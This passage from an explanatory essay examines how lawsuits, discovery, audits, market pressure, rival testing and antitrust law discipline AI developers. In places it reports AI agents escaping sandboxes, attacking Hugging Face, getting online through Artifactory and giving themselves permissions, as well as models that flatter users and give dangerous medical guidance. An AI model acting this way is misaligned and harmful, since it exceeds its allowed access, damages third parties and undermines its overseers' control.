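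| Remedy sought | An order to stop developing and deploying new models; no damages | Safety changes, repayment, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant |
| Defendants' answer | Meta declined to comment; the others did not immediately respond | The state is singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has found; OpenAI has published reports and strengthened safeguards |

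The nonprofits first have to show that they can sue. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time helping members respond to an Aetna policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. Public Citizen and the others will rely on that ruling, but one developer's conduct is less closely tied to an advocacy group's budget than Aetna's policy was to the association's staff time.

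Even if the groups overcome that obstacle, a judge may be reluctant to order five companies to stop their work. The companies can argue that California's legislature considered this danger and chose to require disclosure instead of banning development. They can also object that the groups want to stop lawful research because of what it might lead to. A total halt therefore seems unlikely, though the court could order something narrower, such as isolating test environments from the internet.

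Courts can act quickly when the request is small. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. About a week later a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In September Florida made a much larger request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Hindustan Times reports that after the filing OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear how much Florida's motion influenced that decision.

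California has a stronger case than the nonprofits because it doesn't need to show a loss and is asking for less. Its main difficulty may be its claim of public nuisance, which traditionally covered things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. California cities and counties used such a claim successfully against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance to opioid marketing. OpenAI could argue that its agents attacked one company and did little harm to the general public. The state can answer that OpenAI controlled its agents, or should have, whereas a paint company doesn't decide where people use its paint.

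The penalties depend heavily on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two defendants, the total at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000. Courts have sometimes counted individual misleading messages instead, which is how California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The state might win larger penalties on its claim that OpenAI misled the public, if it can prove that many customers received the statements.

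Other states have brought similar claims about harm to users. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, each in their own state, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They also asked the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

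### What California's investigation has already revealed

The attorney general could demand documents before suing. He served OpenAI with a subpoena around October 1, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, says OpenAI responded to the subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, but OpenAI says it briefed the attorney general's office several times.

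The public still learned something new from the complaint. OpenAI had published 27 incidents in which it lost control of an agent, but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. These are allegations, and some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. But without the investigation, outsiders would not have known that the published list was incomplete.

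Discovery could reveal much more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, expects it to produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The most useful documents would be the messages from June 27, when OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue. An auditor under the Illinois law might ask to see them, but a court can order OpenAI to hand them over and its employees to testify under oath. Unlike investors in a securities case, the state does not automatically have to wait for a ruling on a motion to dismiss before discovery begins.

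### How the tobacco companies' files became public

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954 and collected almost nothing for four decades. The companies argued that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer and that smokers knew the risks. They also spent so much on lawyers that most plaintiffs gave up.

In 1994, executives from seven tobacco companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Later that year Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had copied files from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, leaked thousands of pages to the press and researchers. In one memo from 1963, the company's top lawyer had called nicotine "an addictive drug".

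Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross also sued the industry in 1994, and insisted on discovery, through which they obtained more than 30 million pages. The companies tried to withhold many documents as confidential legal advice, but the judge found evidence that they had used lawyers to conceal a fraud and ordered them to hand over about 39,000 of these documents. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to put their files in a public depository, and a settlement with 46 other states later that year required them to post their documents online. The University of California, San Francisco now runs a searchable archive of more than 14 million documents.

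Researchers have published over a thousand studies based on these files. They learned that company scientists had privately accepted the link between smoking and cancer by the late 1950s, while the companies publicly called it unproven. They also found plans to attract teenage smokers, and secret payments to scientists who questioned the dangers of secondhand smoke. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on the documents when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for 50 years.

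*The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) compares the new chatbot suits with those against tobacco companies. The tobacco suits suggest that discovery can reveal a great deal, but that it can take too long. The files came out more than 40 years after the first suit, and smoking killed millions of people in the meantime. AI developers have also been much more open than tobacco companies about the worst dangers, so their files may reveal less that is new about the risks. The files would be more valuable as a record of skipped tests and ignored alerts.

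### Documents from AI cases so far

The richest source of disclosures has been Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, in which he accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The trial began on April 27, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), but many documents came out earlier. In emails from 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman worried that Musk could end up with sole control of a superhuman AI. In testimony made public in 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

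These documents are relevant to safety because OpenAI's board was supposed to restrain its managers, and the memo helps explain why it didn't. But they mostly concern power and money, because the suit was about a for-profit conversion, and such a case gives lawyers little reason to ask for test logs.

Reuters reported in January 2026 that internal messages produced in New Mexico's suit against Meta showed the company's safety staff objecting to AI companions that could have romantic conversations with minors. Meta said the state had picked documents selectively. The messages are useful because they show that staff had raised the problem before the product caused a public scandal, which no outside test of the chatbot could have shown.

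Plaintiffs can also use documents a company has already published. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Under the Model Spec, the ban on reproducing copyrighted text is a firm limit, but users can override the guidance on medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to use one here. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model.

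### What keeps the rest secret

Most documents that companies hand over in discovery never reach the public. The parties usually agree to a protective order, which lets each side mark its documents confidential, so only the lawyers, experts and court may read them. A California judge must find a strong reason before sealing a document that a party uses to argue its case, but that rule doesn't cover the far larger number of documents that the lawyers only exchange.

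AI developers will have the same good reasons to ask for protective orders as to redact outside reviews. But an email that contains a trade secret may also contain evidence that someone ignored an alert. A judge can order the company to black out the secret and release the evidence, but this takes time and technical knowledge that few courts have.

Settlements keep even more from the public, because a company can pay extra for silence. Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her Chevrolet crashed. Her parents' suit uncovered an ignition switch defect that regulators had missed, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. An engineer working for the family found that General Motors had changed the switch without changing its part number, which had helped to conceal the defect. The company settled confidentially with the family in September 2013 but did not begin recalling cars until the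 following February. It eventually accepted responsibility for 124 deaths.

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from concealing information about a "public hazard" and makes private agreements to conceal such a hazard unenforceable. It is unclear whether a chatbot or an internal model would count as a public hazard. California, where most of the AI cases are, has no equally broad rule.

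Arbitration can prevent a public case from starting. OpenAI's consumer terms have required American users to bring most disputes individually before a private arbitrator, who holds no public hearings and allows less discovery than a court. But such terms don't bind a state attorney general or people who never agreed to them, like the victims at Tumbler Ridge. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a contract can't take away a consumer's right to seek an order protecting the general public.

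The families in the ChatGPT cases may need money soon, and it would be unfair to expect them to refuse a good settlement just to create a public archive. A state is freer to insist on openness. California could follow Minnesota's example and settle only if OpenAI publishes its records of the 80 incidents, with redactions checked by an independent expert. Publication would probably improve safety more than the penalties would, and the state could secure it without waiting for a verdict.

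## Does competition between AI companies reward the safer one?

If OpenAI published its records of the 80 incidents, its customers could compare them with what other developers disclose and switch to a competitor. Rivals could also punish violations by testing each other's models and publicizing the failures, or by suing each other for false advertising.

Customers put pressure on a developer only if they can tell which developer is safer, can switch to it, and would suffer some of the harm themselves. A rival that tests a developer's model needs access to it and some reason to expect that publicizing the results will bring in business. To sue, the rival needs a specific false claim by the developer and evidence that the claim cost it sales.

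### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but customers rarely saw the results. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

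Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Because inspections came at random times, restaurants still waiting for their first grade served as a comparison group. Before grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its score did. Once restaurants had to post their grades, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for the average restaurant. A B raised it by only 0.7%, and a C lowered it by about 1%. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90, but inspectors had probably become more lenient too, since a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90.

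For a while, some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display their grade cards. In those cities, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners took a missing card to mean that the inspector had not come yet.

They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. This result persuaded many other governments to adopt grades, but it has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak in the years before the grades, and illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. The original method showed the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

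In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) challenged that explanation in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The critics' argument is stronger, because it is hard to see why restaurants in counties without grades would have improved just as much and just as fast. But the critics did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so their criticism does not undermine the evidence that diners responded to the grades.

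Later evidence from other cities is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after New York introduced grades, the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, though something else may have caused the difference. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get another. Customers seem to respond most to information they see while choosing a restaurant.

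### Do recalls hurt a company's shares?

Customers also learn about a danger from a product recall, and the change in share price roughly measures how much business investors expect the company to lose. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied drug and car recalls in the United States, including 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981. They found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recall, about 12 times as much by one later summary. If so, the market would strongly deter companies from selling dangerous products.

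Other researchers have struggled to find this effect for cars. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* examined 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016 and found no significant effect in the days around the announcement. Most recalls are routine, so these averages could hide large losses from the worst ones. They still give little reason to expect an ordinary safety failure to cost a company much.

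Jarrell and Peltzman also found that the recalling company's competitors lost value. An AI developer might fear the same result if it exposed a rival's escaped agent, since customers might stop using all agents, including its own.

### When the victim is not a customer

British financial regulators used to announce a case only once, after deciding both the company's guilt and the penalty. Because of this, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) could separate the cost of the penalty from the damage to the company's reputation. It covers 40 announcements made between 2001 and January 2011.

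In 26 cases the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example with misleading advertisements. These companies' shares fell by an average of 2.62% relative to the market over three days, although fines and compensation came to only about 0.31% of their value. In the other 14 cases the company had harmed outsiders, for example when a bank did too little to prevent money laundering. Those companies' shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%, even though their fines were larger relative to their size. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but research on pollution suggests the same pattern.

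*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, with no significant extra loss from damage to their reputations. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the study with newer data and reached the same conclusion. A possible reason is that the people who live downstream from a chemical plant may not be its customers, who may live hundreds of miles away.

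The same problem applies to AI. Suppose a bank's chatbot supplier has a 1% chance each year of leaking the bank's data, which would cost the bank $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the bank should be willing to pay up to that much more each year for a supplier that never leaks. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that the supplier's internal agents will attack other companies and cause $5 billion in damage. That expected loss is $50 million a year, a hundred times as much, but the bank bears none of it and has no financial reason to avoid it.

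Customers may even want the product that does the harm. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. Most of the victims were not the people requesting the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations, before xAI imposed broader restrictions.

Armour and colleagues sensibly concluded in a VoxEU column that penalties should be much greater when a company harms outsiders, because the market won't punish it. The $1 million fine in California's SB 53 is far too small to make up for this lack of market pressure.

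### Do AI customers act on safety?

No published figures appear to show customers leaving OpenAI because of the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI's sales had fallen in July, the attack's effect would be hard to separate from that of a rival's new model or a price cut.

Consumers did react to a different dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled in a day, according to the app-data firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. This is weak evidence of how people would respond to a skipped safety test, because the dispute was easy to understand and deleting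 an app takes almost no effort. The episode also shows that a large customer can punish a developer for being too restrictive.

Business customers have more at stake and can ask harder questions before signing a contract. But in a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% had changed their AI supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Businesses probably care a lot about data leaks and unreliable answers, which hurt them directly, but it is much less clear that they care how a developer tests models they will never use.

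Insurers could give customers a reason to choose a careful developer by charging more to cover companies that use a riskier developer's models. They provide no such incentive if they exclude all AI risks from coverage. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet.

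AI developers already receive public safety grades. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Its expert reviewers rely mostly on published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, whereas the Los Angeles inspectors went into the kitchens. The grades would not have helped a customer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and there is no good evidence that they affect sales. Grades based on the Illinois audits could be much more informative, particularly if they appeared on the page where a business chooses its model.

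### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models behaved at least as well as its own overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including developing biological weapons. Every model except o3 was sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking its safety rules. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time when it was unsure, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

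These results are fairly credible because each company published some that favored its competitor. But they were already out of date when the companies published them, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 nearly three weeks earlier. The tests also covered only the models, not how either company behaved. The companies called the exercise a pilot, and they do not appear to have published another exchange on that scale.

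A developer can also make this kind of testing difficult. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing model. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but a less cooperative company could refuse. A legal right to test competitors' public models would solve this.

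Outsiders can see some failures without inside access. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the company. xAI published one the following month, although the criticism may not have been the reason. Rivals' staff can be useful critics because they know what a careful release involves.

### Rivals as plaintiffs

The Lanham Act, a federal trademark and advertising law, lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising. The company must show that the claim was likely to mislead buyers about something that matters to them, and that the claim reduced its own sales or damaged its reputation. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that federal rules on juice labels did not prevent the juice maker POM Wonderful from suing Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. POM lost the jury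 trial two years later.

An AI developer has the expertise to recognize a false claim about a competitor's monitoring and the money to sue over it. If the case survived dismissal, discovery could uncover the competitor's test logs. But the developer would have to prove that customers chose the competitor because of the claim, and a court might decide that a safety framework is not advertising. The competitor could also countersue and demand the developer's own logs, which may be the biggest deterrent.

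AI companies are willing to sue each other. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that a federal judge let Musk's companies proceed with a claim that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to limit competition in AI. But no developer appears to have sued another over a false safety claim.

### Can competition make developers less careful?

Competition rewards companies for giving customers what they want, as when New York garages passed polluting cars on emissions tests to keep the owners happy. AI customers mostly want capable models soon. If a developer with sales of $5 billion a month delayed a model for more testing and lost 4% of its sales to competitors for six months, it would lose $1.2 billion in sales. To recover that, it would need to win 2% more sales for a year from customers who value the testing. In Los Angeles, having an A hygiene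 grade rather than a B raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5%, but diners could see the grade and were protecting themselves from food poisoning.

Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes AI companies' founding principles as giving way to a race for market share. Some of the companies' statements support this view. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that in July 2026, senior staff from several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

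Competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind the following May, though governments were also pressing for such documents. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that day, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

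A developer can fairly easily match a competitor's promise to admit evaluators. But it may lose customers if it slows its research, so competition is much more likely to produce a new framework or a better audit than a slowdown.

### Is it legal to slow down together?

Developers that would lose customers by slowing down alone have a reason to slow down together. But US antitrust law, particularly the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between competitors.

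On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for industrywide cooperation to slow development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California, and asked to represent paying users nationwide. They argue that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

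The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety or to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). One subscriber, the lawyer Cheyenne Hunt, argues that the companies had met privately since July and agreed not to compete on safety standards just as Congress was preparing to impose some. The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit* quotes her complaint that the companies wrote the deal, enforce it and can rewrite it.

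Her worry has some history behind it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical of safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

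The companies had not responded to the allegations by the day after the filing, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Their best defense is probably that they never made an agreement. Four executives can share an opinion in public without promising each other anything, and the essay acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work, which the subscribers could use as evidence that he meant to go ahead without one.

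The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI paused some training in September and Anthropic has since delayed its next top model, but each can say it had its own reasons. Private messages about a shared timetable would make the subscribers' case much stronger.

A broad ruling against the companies could harm safety by discouraging useful cooperation. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* distinguishes between advocating safeguards and agreeing to restrict development. Sharing test results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, does not restrict anyone's development and should carry much less legal risk than a common release schedule. Congress could also require every developer to pass the same tests before training or releasing a more powerful model, which would slow the companies down without an agreement among themselves.

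## Do these checks strengthen or weaken one another, and can they prevent a catastrophe?

Unless Congress requires tests before release, exposing and punishing a safety violation will usually take several people, because the person who knows about it can rarely prove it or impose a penalty.

### From a skipped test to a lawsuit

Suppose a publicly traded developer promises to test whether each model can help people with biological weapons before its staff start using it. A manager skips the test on one model to save three weeks. An engineer notices and reports it through the company's anonymous channel, then to California's attorney general. The engineer can name the model and the date, but the attorney general's office may have nobody free to check.

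Months later, the company's annual auditor reads the engineer's report, looks for a test log and finds none. Outsiders have more reason to believe an auditor than an anonymous employee. But the public version of the audit says only that the company departed from its framework once, and the model stays on sale.

A short seller sees that sentence, hires biologists to question the model and learns that it gives dangerous help. When the short seller publishes this, large customers suspend their contracts and the shares fall 12%. Shareholders now have a loss to sue over. The audit and the short seller's report may give their lawyers enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. If they do, the lawyers obtain the manager's messages in discovery.

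The process can stop at any point. If the auditor never sees the engineer's report and checks only a sample of the tests, it may miss the gap. If the company redacts the sentence about its framework, the short seller won't know where to look. If the model turns out to be harmless, the share price may not move, and then investors will have no case. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and SpaceX's shareholders would have to bring their claims individually.

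If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, a violation would end in a lawsuit about 3% of the time. The real odds of some penalty are higher, because the attorney general could act on the engineer's report alone and an injured person could sue even if the share price didn't fall. But the manager's messages might not come out until two years after the skipped test, and by then the company would probably have released several more models.

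### The collapse of Equity Funding

In 1973 a similar sequence brought down Equity Funding, an American company that sold life insurance and mutual funds, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). The SEC had received allegations of false accounting at the company as early as 1971. On March 6, 1973, a former officer, Ronald Secrist, told Raymond Dirks, who analyzed insurance shares for large investors, that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks interviewed staff, some of whom confirmed the fraud, and urged the *Wall Street Journal* to write about it. The paper's Los Angeles bureau chief did not believe such a massive fraud could go unnoticed, and feared a libel suit.

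Dirks also told his clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding's securities. Within two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. California's insurance regulators seized the company's records and found evidence of the fraud only after the halt. The SEC sued, the *Journal* ran the story on its front page, and the company went into receivership. A grand jury indicted 22 people, all of whom pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial.

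The authorities seem to have acted because the share price fell, after ignoring two years of warnings. An AI safety violation might not cause a similar fall, since it may give investors a less obvious reason to sell than learning that an insurer's assets did not exist.

### What an employee may tell an investor

The SEC censured Dirks for passing inside information to people who traded on it, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the censure. The Court held that someone who receives inside information may not trade on it if the insider broke a duty to shareholders by disclosing it and the recipient knew or should have known. Whether disclosure breaks that duty depends largely on whether the insider stood to gain personally. The gain could be money, a better reputation that would raise the insider's future earnings, or the benefit of making a gift to a friend who trades. Secrist wanted to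 expose a fraud, so Dirks had not broken the rule.

So if an engineer tells a short seller about a falsified safety test purely to expose it, probably neither of them would break insider-trading law. If the engineer took a fee or a share of the profits, both could face prosecution. MedSec could share in the bet against St. Jude because its researchers had found the flaws from outside the company.

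Even an unpaid tip to an investor is risky. Vollmer (2021), in *Explaining Dirks*, argues that courts, prosecutors and the SEC have since stretched "personal benefit" to include remote and intangible returns. *Dirks* also concerns only insider trading, so the developer could still dismiss the engineer or sue over a confidentiality agreement, and California's whistleblower laws do not protect such a tip. Going to the attorney general or the SEC would be much safer.

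Auditors should be equally careful. The Court noted that accountants, consultants and other outsiders who receive a company's secrets in order to work for it can owe its shareholders the same duty as an insider.

Short sellers can claim SEC rewards. The agency accepts an outsider's analysis, even of public documents, if it reveals something not generally known. In 2022 news organizations reported that the short seller Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, had won about $14 million for information about Focus Media, a Chinese advertising company. A reward could make an investigation worthwhile even when the share price barely moves, but only if the SEC finds a securities violation and collects a penalty. The rules generally exclude people at firms that the company hired to check its compliance, so an AI auditor might not qualify.

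### When a finding helps attackers

A report that exposes a weak safeguard can also help people who want to get past it, but keeping the weakness secret gives the company less reason to fix it quickly. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that once a software flaw became public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This supports security researchers' usual practice of giving a company a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish it.

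An auditor who described exactly how OpenAI's agents got online through Artifactory could have helped attackers break into other companies that use the same software. The auditor should therefore warn the software's maker before publishing such details. As with other redactions, someone other than the AI developer should decide what to leave out.

### Does fear of lawsuits make companies less candid?

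A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep fewer records. General Motors hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate its ignition switch scandal. He reported in 2014 that some employees had taken no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. A 2008 GM training presentation had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous".

Outside reviews can become less useful too. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and the specialists who investigate data breaches. They found that a company's lawyers often hire these specialists so that the company can claim the findings are confidential legal advice. To strengthen that claim, the lawyers may tell the specialists not to put recommendations in writing, or limit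 who can read the report. An AI developer could handle a voluntary audit the same way. It will have less freedom under the Illinois law, which requires a signed report.

Lawsuits can also lead companies to promise less. Pao and colleagues advise them to check their statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which turn a general message into a claim that a court can test. A developer might then change "we monitor every internal agent" to "we monitor our agents". But the same lawyers also advise companies to document the facts behind each claim before making it, which should make the remaining claims more reliable.

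Plaintiffs sometimes use a company's candor against it. Platkin LLP's complaint on behalf of the nonprofits against five developers cites Anthropic's admission to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Cautious lawyers might leave such admissions out of future disclosures.

The law can also push companies to admit safety problems. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, Anthropic's filing discloses that models were observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and giving themselves permissions. If Anthropic had left this out, it might have faced a claim under the strict rule for new listings. Liability therefore seems most likely to discourage informal notes and voluntary promises, and to encourage disclosures that the law already requires. Lawmakers can limit the damage by specifying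 which test logs and incident records a developer must keep.

### How aviation and medicine encourage reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

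Partly in response, the United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes their names and circulates the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their license for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

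Denmark offers clearer evidence that people report more when they are protected. In 2001 it made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Its air traffic control service received 980 reports in the following year, up from about 15 a year. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

The evidence from medicine is less clear. A survey of 2,637 American and Canadian doctors, published in 2006 by Thomas Gallagher and colleagues, found that the two groups had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors, even though Canadian doctors face fewer lawsuits. Shame and habit may therefore matter as much as the law. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation in 2001. New claims later fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, although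 the study had no comparison group.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a national AI incident database modeled on the aviation system, which would help developers learn from one another's accidents. But an AI developer may profit from the practice that caused an incident, whereas a pilot has a strong personal reason to prevent the next crash. So it would make sense to fully protect individual staff who report incidents, and to protect companies only partly. The law could keep the report itself out of court but leave the underlying logs open to regulators and plaintiffs, so that a company couldn't hide evidence by reporting it.

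### A harm too large to pay for

Financial penalties after the fact can't take more than the offender has, however strong the evidence. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person could lose at most $30,000 in a lawsuit, so they have too little reason to be careful.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ is the harm. Society does best when the injurer chooses x to make

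x + p(x) × ℓ

as small as possible. But an injurer with assets of only y, who is indifferent to risk and always liable for accidents, will minimize x + p(x) × y instead. When y is smaller than ℓ, the injurer will usually spend too little on care.

Now take an AI company worth $1.5 trillion with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

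The company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most

0.01 × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion.

Suppose the company could remove the danger by spending $50 billion. Society would gain $50 billion overall, but the company would be $35 billion worse off. If its managers care only about the company's value, they won't spend the money. A larger fine would make no difference because the company already stands to lose everything, which means F in the condition G > p × F has reached its maximum.

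Shavell finds that the problem is smaller when a company is liable only for carelessness, because a careful company then escapes liability. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%. If the company were liable for any accident, the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by 0.6% of $1.5 trillion, or $9 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs. If courts would find the company careless only if it lacked the safeguard, buying it would save the company the full $15 billion in expected liability, which is more than the safeguard costs. But this rule wouldn't make the company buy the $50 billion safeguard.

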